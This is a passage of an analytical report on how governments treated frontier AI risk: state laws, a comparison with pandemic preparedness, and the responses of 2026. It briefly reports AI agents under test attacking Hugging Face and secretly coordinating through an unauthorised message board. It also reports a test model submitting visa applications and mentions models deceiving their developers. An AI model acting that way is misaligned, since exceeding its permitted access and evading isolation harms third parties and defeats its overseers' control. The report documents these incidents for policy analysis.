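New York kept or added some stricter terms. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new office and pay their share of its costs before operating a frontier model in the state. Unlike the licences Sam Altman proposed in 2023, this registration covers only names, owners and contacts, so the office cannot withhold a licence from an unsafe model.

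Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the law's main addition as a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, and the developer must publish the report with any sensitive details removed. An earlier draft of California's law would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, but the final law left them out.

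| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
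| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to California's heavier duties. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers, for instance, deaths and injuries caused by loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

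Congress could also undo much of this with a single act. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the federal attempts to override state AI laws up to November 2026 were an executive order, a proposed framework for legislation and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act fared worse. It dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". As in Europe, lawmakers retreated on the rules for everyday decisions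 by AI while the rules on catastrophe stayed. The British institute likewise dropped its work on bias and kept its work on weapons. If officials had mainly been correcting an exaggerated fear of catastrophe, we would expect them to have dropped the frontier rules first.

### What officials kept on paper

Governments also kept sponsoring assessments of the danger. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. According to Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, the nearly 300-page report sorts the risks into malicious use, which includes biological and chemical attacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control, bias and unreliability; and systemic effects.

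The experts disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and how serious the risks were. They also found that developers could not quantify risk the way other safety-critical industries do. The report therefore gave no overall probability of catastrophe, so a later edition could not show that the probability had fallen. Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, thinks the whole approach is too narrow. In his view, safety also depends on the people and organisations around a model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

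The second edition, published in February 2026, again covered weapons, cyber-attack and loss of control, so the scientists had not dropped these subjects. This is weaker evidence about ministers, who can support a report without agreeing with it or acting on it.

Britain's public risk register does not show whether officials considered an AI catastrophe more likely in 2023 than they did in 2025. The August 2023 register, published three months before the Bletchley summit, listed AI among "chronic" risks, which build up over time. The government scores sudden emergencies such as floods and pandemics for likelihood and impact, but it did not score the chronic risks.

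The United States sets military policy through an annual defence authorisation act. The act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee was to study how the technology might develop towards artificial general intelligence, what rivals were doing, and how to keep people able to override such systems. Congress thus put the control of highly capable AI into federal law, but as a planning task for the armed forces, with no duty on developers. The act runs to thousands of pages, and many of those who voted for it probably didn't know about the committee.

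### Conviction or inertia

A law can stay in force because no one repeals it, so the best evidence that governments took frontier AI risk seriously is any duty they created, funded or strengthened after February 2025.

By this test, the European duties are ambiguous. The 2024 act had already set their starting date, so the Commission could let them begin by doing nothing. But officials still had to finish the code of practice. They did so under American pressure, and the finished code includes loss of control in its list of risks. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when she read out the extinction statement in 2023 and when it published the code in 2025. By then she had stopped talking about extinction, but the part of her administration that dealt with frontier AI was still working on the risk. Judging by her speeches alone would therefore overstate the retreat.

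The state laws clearly pass the test. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois then passed a stricter law, by 110 votes to 0 in its House and 52 to 5 in its Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). All three governors are Democrats and may have enjoyed defying Trump, but that cannot explain why no Republican in the Illinois House voted against the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a similar bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

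It is harder to say how strongly these legislators believe in the danger. California's legislators wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could still vote for a law that mostly makes companies disclose what they know. The laws require little of developers, and OpenAI has endorsed their common approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Both facts are consistent with officials believing in the risk but putting growth first, or with officials regulating only as far as the developers allowed.

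Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, but he later signed SB 53, whose main duties also cover only the largest developers. Legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further laws. His stated objection therefore applied to both bills. The greater difference between them was that SB 1047 required more of developers.

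The new laws also are little direct evidence about the officials of 2023, since state legislators had no part in Bletchley or in Biden's order. They do weaken the claim that belief in the risk vanished from American government when Biden left. Politicians whom Trump could not replace still held that belief and had the power to legislate on it.

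## Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 as a comparison

It is hard to know whether the officials who went quiet about AI in 2025 still feared a catastrophe. Beliefs about pandemics are easier to judge, because after 2020 hardly any official could doubt that a pandemic can kill millions. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* reports that at a United Nations meeting in September 2026, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) linked COVID-19 to more than 20 million excess deaths and over $10 trillion in economic losses. If governments still let their pandemic preparations lapse, a fading policy does not show that officials never believed in the danger.

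The 2023 extinction statement compared AI with pandemics, but the economists and health officials who have described how preparedness fades were writing about disease. Applying their account to the retreat on AI is this report's inference.

### Panic and neglect

*From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* gave the pattern its name. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, established by the World Bank, published it in 2017, after the Ebola and Zika epidemics. During an epidemic, frightened governments spend heavily. Afterwards, preparedness has to compete for money with hospitals and schools, whose benefits voters can see. A vaccine factory that stands idle for ten years looks like waste, even if the country will need it in the eleventh. The money runs out, trained people find other jobs, and the next epidemic starts the cycle again.

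This resembles the issue-attention cycle, but it mainly concerns budgets and can happen even if everyone still believes in the danger. The summary of the World Bank's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) treated another pandemic as a certainty in the "not-too-distant future" and called the world's investment "woefully inadequate". CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that one of the report's 12 recommendations was for every country to commit to assessing its preparedness by the end of 2019, when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan.

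The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, founded by the WHO and the World Bank, complained of the same cycle in September 2019. Specialists had therefore described the pattern, and predicted the harm it would do, before COVID-19 produced the worst example of it.

### What Biden asked for and what Congress approved

In September 2021 Biden's staff published a plan to develop, test and make vaccines much faster, and compared it to the Apollo moon programme. The plan would have cost $65.3 billion, according to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*, with the first $15 billion to come from a spending bill already before Congress. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, said another serious pandemic was reasonably likely soon, "possibly even within the next decade", and that it could be worse than COVID-19 (ABC 17 News' *White House releases new plan to better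 respond to future pandemics*).

| Date | Proposal | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | White House plan | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years | Congress never funded it as a whole |
| September 2021 | First version of Build Back Better, Biden's main spending bill | $51.8 billion for public health and preparedness | Negotiators cut it |
| Late 2021 | Later version of the same bill | $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation | The bill never became law |
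| March 2022 | Biden's budget for 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years | Congress did not approve it |
| 2023 | Biden's budget for 2024 | $20 billion over five years | Congress did not approve it |

The sums cover slightly different things. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) includes the public health workforce in the $51.8 billion, while the Institute for Progress (IFP) figure of $2.7 billion is for pandemics alone. Even so, the proposals shrank quickly, and Biden's party controlled both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022. Anita Cicero, a health security specialist quoted in The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, feared the plan would be just "a smart unfunded mandate" without money.

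Congress had been generous during the emergency. MM+M, a trade magazine, put its pandemic relief at $370 billion, including money for tests, vaccines and healthcare providers, all of it spent by the time legislators dropped further COVID-19 funding from a budget bill in March 2022. That is about 137 times the $2.7 billion they then failed to pass for the next pandemic. (Congress did keep paying the ordinary annual budgets of the health agencies.)

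Biden's officials still called the danger urgent. In an October 2022 memorandum quoted by Healio (2024), Biden counted pandemic preparedness among the country's "top national and international security priorities". But his next request for new money was less than a quarter of the previous one, which had also covered foreign aid and diplomacy. He probably asked for less because he had learned what Congress would refuse.

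COVID-19 showed how bad a pandemic can be, but not how likely the next one is, so an official can accept that it killed millions and still think the next is a century away. The formula from the worked example on competition, in which a measure is worth its cost if p × L × r is greater than C, shows how much that likelihood matters. Suppose a legislator ignores the deaths, counts only America's share of the economic losses, roughly a quarter of $10 trillion, and accepts the estimate in Think Global Health of a one in four chance of another pandemic as deadly within a decade. The expected loss is then 0.25 × $2.5 trillion, or $625 billion, and the $65.3 billion plan is worth its cost if it removes just over a tenth of that.

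A colleague who expects one such pandemic a century puts the chance in any decade at about 10 per cent, which makes her expected loss $250 billion. The full plan would have to prevent about 26 per cent of that loss to justify its cost, so she could reasonably vote against it. The $2.7 billion would have to prevent only about 1 per cent. A low estimate of the risk could therefore explain why Congress refused the full plan, but it does not explain well why Congress failed to pass even the $2.7 billion.

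### An office that the law required

Congress did pass one reform, the bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, which required the White House to set up an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened in August 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*.

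Accounts of the office's size differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, Time counted 18 in January 2025, and a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health of more than 20 experts. The former leader also said that Trump inherited six staff, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, the biosecurity official Trump had appointed to the White House, resigned in July.

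The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, in charge. One former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office "as an army of one". By then the United States had seen a record measles outbreak, and an Ebola outbreak in Congo was on track to become the largest ever. Around the start of December, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., made Brenner acting head of the FDA, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. It is unclear who will run the office now.

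The White House told NOTUS that the National Security Council and two other councils were handling preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that a reorganisation is not in itself a sign of less preparedness, and that a separate office had divided pandemic work from the rest of biodefence. But it points out that Trump cut the National Security Council's staff, which left fewer people to do the work, whichever office was responsible.

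The office shows why laws should not be trusted too much. The PREVENT Pandemics Act bound the White House, which could leave the office unstaffed without being fined. The AI laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois instead bind companies, and a government agency can fine those that ignore them.

Staff shortages also held up a policy that Trump wanted. In May 2025 he ordered a halt to some "gain-of-function" research, which can make a germ more dangerous, and set deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidelines. More than a year later his officials had not issued them. A former official told NOTUS that the people working on the subject "keep turning over". Trump was worried enough about laboratory accidents to stop the research, so the missing guidelines did not reflect a lack of concern on his part.

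### Vaccines and the WHO

On 5 August 2025 Kennedy announced that his department would wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines. These vaccines give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, and manufacturers can redesign them within weeks, which makes them useful against a new disease. In May the department had cancelled Moderna's contract to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu.

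Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections, a claim that many vaccine scientists rejected. That spring his department had announced a $500 million programme to make vaccines against viruses with pandemic potential using an older method based on whole killed viruses. He was therefore disputing the remedy (r in the formula) without denying the danger. Trump had even less reason to deny it. He was president in 2020, spent three nights in hospital with COVID-19, and funded the crash programme that brought the first mRNA vaccines into use.

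Trump also ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order. He complained that the organisation had mishandled COVID-19 and asked America for too much money. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, a hostile account from a partisan Canadian outlet. Trump accepted that COVID-19 was dangerous and blamed the WHO for failing to contain it, whereas he gave no view on the danger of AI.

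### An agreement that no country can sign yet

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. They left out the hardest part, an annex setting up a system for sharing pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs and get a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of what they made, at least half of it as a donation.

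The agreement does not yet bind anyone, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text, and negotiators planned three more rounds before May 2027 (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

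The dispute is over who benefits from sharing pathogens' genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want anonymous access to the sequences, while poorer ones object that they would hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. Governments that agree entirely about a danger can still spend years on a dispute like this. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told them in November that the real deadline was the next pandemic.

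Governments meanwhile continued to express concern about the danger. In the draft declaration for that September's UN meeting, they said they "remain concerned that the world is still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026).

Governments have been slower to fund preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and training. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more a year in international funding. In 2024 the fund asked for much less, $2 billion in new pledges over several years, and donors promised about half of it at a pledging event in Brazil that October. Roughly two-thirds of that came from the Biden administration, which had less than three months left in office.

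### Britain's inquiry

From its first edition in 2008, Britain's public risk register treated an influenza pandemic as one of the gravest emergencies the country faced. Yet Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, found in her first report in July 2024 that the country had been "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency. Officials had planned for influenza and given too little thought to other diseases. They had also moved staff from pandemic work to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

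Hallett's findings are better evidence about belief than anything from Washington, because the risk register recorded what officials thought before the disaster. Officials wrote that a pandemic was likely and would be terrible, and kept the entry for over a decade, but still moved staff to the more pressing work of planning for Brexit. The competition view describes the same kind of change in priorities in AI.

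Labour ministers published their response in January 2025, a month before they removed "safety" from the AI institute's name. They promised a full national pandemic exercise, the first in nearly ten years, and held it that autumn. Hallett wanted one at least every three years. A better test will be whether their successors hold another in 2028, because ministers ran this one while her inquiry was still taking evidence and in the news.

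### What lasted

Countries kept some of what they had built. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, to let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert. The United States rejected the amendments, but they are in force in most other countries. Gulf News reports that since 2023 governments have expanded surveillance centres, arrangements for sharing pathogens, and local production of vaccines and tests. British ministers sold an unfinished public vaccine centre in Oxfordshire in 2022, but Moderna has since opened an mRNA factory on the same science campus.

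Knowledge of how to handle outbreaks also outlasted the posts. In 2026 the White House brought Rachel Idowu back to the National Security Council to help with Ebola, and she had worked on the 2014 epidemic. Biden's pandemic office left the council a playbook for outbreaks, though former officials did not know how closely anyone was following it. In November 2026 KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed directors for the agency that pays for emergency vaccines and for the readiness office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the post of US coordinator for global health security was vacant.

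AI policy shows a similar pattern. Testers in both countries kept testing while the American centre had no permanent head, much as the health agencies kept working while the White House office stood empty. Keeping a laboratory running takes little effort once the scientists are there, but coordination between departments stops as soon as leaders lose interest. Both fields received little new public money, except for the British AI institute, which received extra funding in October 2026.

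### How far the parallel with AI holds

COVID-19 happened, whereas the AI catastrophe that officials discussed in 2023 was a forecast. If governments neglect a danger that has just killed millions, they are even more likely to neglect one that has killed nobody, so we can infer little from their neglect of AI risk about whether they believed in it. We know from other evidence that officials believed in the risk of pandemics, but the comparison doesn't show that they believed in the risk from AI.

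The record on pandemics can greatly change what a historian infers from the retreat on AI. Suppose she starts with even odds that the officials of 2023 believed in the danger. She thinks the probability that they would retreat is 0.9 if they never believed in it, but only 0.2 if they did, because she assumes that people who believe in a catastrophe rarely drop the subject. By Bayes' rule, the retreat then makes it 82% likely that they never believed. If reading the record on pandemics leads her to raise the 0.2 to 0.7, that likelihood falls to 56%. These figures are invented, but she would be right to make a large change, because governments have retreated in this way after several epidemics.

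The historian might reasonably stop short of 0.7, because part of the retreat on pandemics had a cause that AI policy lacked. COVID-19 rules closed schools and businesses, and many Americans came to resent them. In 2026, Trump's spokesperson was still complaining to NOTUS about "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". AI safety policy didn't require anyone to stay at home. If she settles on 0.5 for this reason, she ends at 64 to 36. But resentment can't fully explain why pandemics are neglected, since the World Bank's group described the pattern three years before the first lockdown.

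The two cases also differ in cost. Preparing for pandemics takes billions in taxes, which legislators might refuse however frightened they are. Biden's reporting rule for AI developers cost the government very little, so a tight budget can't explain why Washington dropped it. That makes dropping the rule more suspicious than refusing to fund pandemic preparedness.

Industry had opposite interests in the two cases. Vaccine makers profit when governments prepare for pandemics, yet preparedness still faded. Many AI developers and their investors wanted lighter regulation, and by 2025 they were asking for it openly. Officials who feared an AI catastrophe therefore faced pressure to relax precautions that officials who feared a pandemic did not face. This is another reason not to infer from the AI retreat that officials didn't believe in the risk.

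The comparison with pandemics is weakest when it comes to what governments said. Governments that let pandemic budgets shrink kept declaring that the world was unprepared, but at the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi, governments stopped mentioning an AI catastrophe at all. The pandemic record shows that officials can believe in a danger without funding protection against it, but it gives much less reason to think they would stop talking about it. Anyone who thinks the officials of 2023 still feared AI in 2025 needs another explanation for their silence, such as a wish to please Washington or reassure investors.

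## How officials responded when the risks returned to the news in 2026

In February 2026 American officials still talked about AI much as they had in Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser recalled that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among Kratsios's themes in New Delhi.

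Over the next ten months, public attention and evidence of danger both returned while Trump, Vance and many of their colleagues were still in office. This period is the closest thing to a test of the five views, but the test is flawed because the new evidence, the headlines and the developers' warnings mostly arrived together, as they had in 2023, with the main exception in April.

### Mythos, April to June

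In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave only about 40 organisations access. A week before the announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity firms about the security of AI models, according to CNA's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance became more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos and told the companies, "We all need to work together on this."

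Coverage of the release can't explain the call, because the call came first. But Anthropic had been discussing the model's capabilities with the government, so the officials probably learned of the danger from the developer, as the fifth view would predict. Vance and Bessent were also not returning to a belief they had held in 2023, since neither took part in that year's turn toward frontier AI risk.

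Some of Bessent's concern also came from warnings about the systems that move money between banks, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. After the release, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to an extraordinary meeting about Mythos. The Fed then went at least three months without access to the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), so it could not test the software it had warned the banks about.

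The administration asked Anthropic not to give any more organisations access. On 19 May, Vance told reporters that an executive order on AI safety was coming (summarised in Wichita Liberty's *JD Vance White House Briefing*, 2026). In June, Trump signed the order, which set up voluntary testing.

The Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model were compulsory. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the June crackdown on Anthropic. By mid-June, security experts were asking Trump to ease the limits on Mythos, according to BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026). The controls are some evidence that officials feared Mythos, but they applied to one company that the administration was already feuding with.

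### From the Hugging Face attack to Trump's "hoax"

In July about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice for roughly a week. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* describes an independent review on 26 August, which found that agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

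Congress's most visible responses came in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and on 15 September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to pass AI legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The members called the incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for slower development of frontier AI to leave time for safety measures and outside evaluation, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported him.

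The timing fits the attention view, though the review had been public for less than three weeks. The list of signatories fits it less well, because at least four of them already knew about the danger. Ted Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Don Beyer, who led the group, had long taken the risk of extinction seriously. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published their draft law before the attack.

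Republican leaders rejected the letter's request. On 13 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. The next day Trump called the fears a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes him. He also argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. The House recessed a day early, until after the midterm elections, without acting on the letter.

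Vance asked why AI companies wanted the government to regulate them and called their efforts a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would address the risks and keep America ahead of China.

This episode is evidence against the developer view. The heads of leading AI companies asked publicly and almost at once for a slower pace, and the president refused within two days. Trump also denied that AI could cause a catastrophe, which he had neither affirmed nor denied during the retreat. But he offered no evidence about AI itself, and three months earlier he had ordered tests of models' cyber-attack capabilities.

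### The White House accord

Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

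The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In one way they promised less than companies did in Seoul in 2024, because the accord sets no risk threshold and does not commit them to withholding a dangerous model. It does add the outside auditor and the board committee, which would make a broken promise easier to notice.

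The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is a modest description of losing control of AI. Trump signed the commitment on the same day he ordered agencies to call the technology "super intelligence".

### Vance in September and Vance in Paris

After the meeting Vance spoke about loss of control, which he had never mentioned in Paris. He said many Americans thought of Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity, and imagined machines seizing nuclear weapons and killing people. "That's just not gonna happen", he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*.

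Someone can dismiss Skynet's killer robots and still worry about software that breaks into computers nobody told it to attack. Vance blamed that sort of failure on developers "not actually being careful about what they're doing". He therefore accepted the problem on a small scale but denied it on a large one, and he gave no reason why the first could not grow into the second.

He was more worried about cyber-attacks, which he had not named in Paris. He now called them the "most obvious negative use case" of frontier models and spoke of a "remarkable ability" to help hackers. The concern he showed in April had therefore lasted almost six months, while he also opposed a slowdown.

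His distrust of large companies had not changed. He warned against "cartel-like activity" among the leading developers, and against protecting them from lawsuits the way American law protects websites from liability for what users post (IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield*). He preferred to rely on competition, existing agencies and the law on defective products. But he was milder about regulation than he had been in Paris, and said careful rules "can actually make us safer". He objected to the timing, saying "I don't think anybody regulates well in the middle of a panic."

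That worry is sensible, and the history of encryption supports it. But in the months of 2025 when nobody was panicking, Trump's administration was trying to stop the states from regulating AI and had no federal rules to offer instead.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the task force is meant to coordinate federal work so that America continues to lead the world in AI.

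The Super Intelligence Force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar trouble.

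The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the leaders would do to a company that stayed silent. Twenty-one months after Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement, his officials were sternly urging companies to report incidents.

The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The president had just called fears about these risks a hoax, yet the three areas correspond closely to the dangers in Biden's 2023 definition. Commissioning a report takes little commitment, but the inclusion of model control suggests that officials were not sure loss of control was fiction.

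On 3 December the task force met the six companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

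The accord had contained no such dates, and the officials obtained them a month after the midterms.

The White House added that, in the government's assessment, recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. This is a rare case of American officials publicly judging the size of a particular AI danger. They could have made a similar statement about frontier risk in early 2025 if they had reached a judgement on it.

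### The dialogue with China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Neither government accepted a limit on what it may build.

On 3 October, Bessent spoke in favour of more cooperation with China and criticised "alarmism", according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Yet in April he had summoned bankers to an emergency meeting. Like Vance, he may have shared only some of the fears of 2023, thinking cyber-attacks a real danger and extinction a silly one.

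The competition view predicts that officials who feared both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory would talk to China. But the dialogue came after the Hugging Face attack and during the September headlines, so it might equally have been a gesture to a worried public.

### Danger as an argument for going faster

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) gives a more cynical account. If American leadership in AI is a matter of national security, the administration can call any slowdown strategically dangerous and use grave language about AI as a reason to speed up.

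Trump's words partly support this, since he described the stakes of losing to China as enormous but dismissed the danger from AI itself. On 29 September he said that whoever wins in superintelligence will win every other competition, and that he would never stifle its development, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*. When a reporter mentioned Bill Gates's warning that AI could kill up to a billion people, Trump answered that Gates no longer said so.

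A wish for primacy doesn't explain everything the administration did. It fits the export controls on Mythos, which kept a powerful tool from foreigners. But the administration also asked Anthropic to stop giving more organisations access, and many of those that already had it were American companies using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Fear of cyber-attacks is the simpler explanation for that request.

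Still, the argument gives a good reason to leave out statements about China's progress when counting alarming official statements in late 2026. An official can make such statements without thinking that frontier AI might escape control.

### Congress, Britain and the European Union

On 19 November, two and a half weeks after the election, Beyer, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. In the announcement, Whitesides named two frontier risks, "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus has no power to make law, but it plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system goes wrong. Lau and colleagues add that Trahan wants her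 revised bill to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

In London, Andy Burnham sounded more alarmed in November than Trump's officials did. His ministers had already promised the AI Security Institute more money and proposed amendments to the cybersecurity bill. He could also consult the institute's testers, whereas the Fed had to warn its banks before it could examine Mythos.

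European regulators had less need to improvise. The Commission's power to fine frontier developers began weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but that date was set in 2024, so the timing is not evidence of renewed concern. It does show an advantage of passing a law while concern is high, because its provisions take effect on schedule even if concern has faded.

The table sorts the American and British responses by how much they commit anyone to do.

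| | United States, federal government | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Warnings to companies and banks, April; letter from ten House members and dialogue with China, September; House caucus, November | Burnham's statement, November |
| Voluntary promises | Testing framework, June; White House accord, September, with dates added in December | Independent tests offered to developers, November |
| Spending | $20 million a year for the testing centre, approved only by a House committee | £120 million for the institute, promised in October |
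| Binding duties | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Amendments to the cybersecurity bill, not yet law |

In neither country did the year's events produce a general legal duty on frontier developers.

### What each view can claim

Burnham and the House members began speaking of catastrophe again within weeks or months of the new incidents. This timing doesn't show whether they had believed in the danger all along or had just started reading about it. Actions that officials took before the public knew, and duties that continue after the public has lost interest, are more informative.

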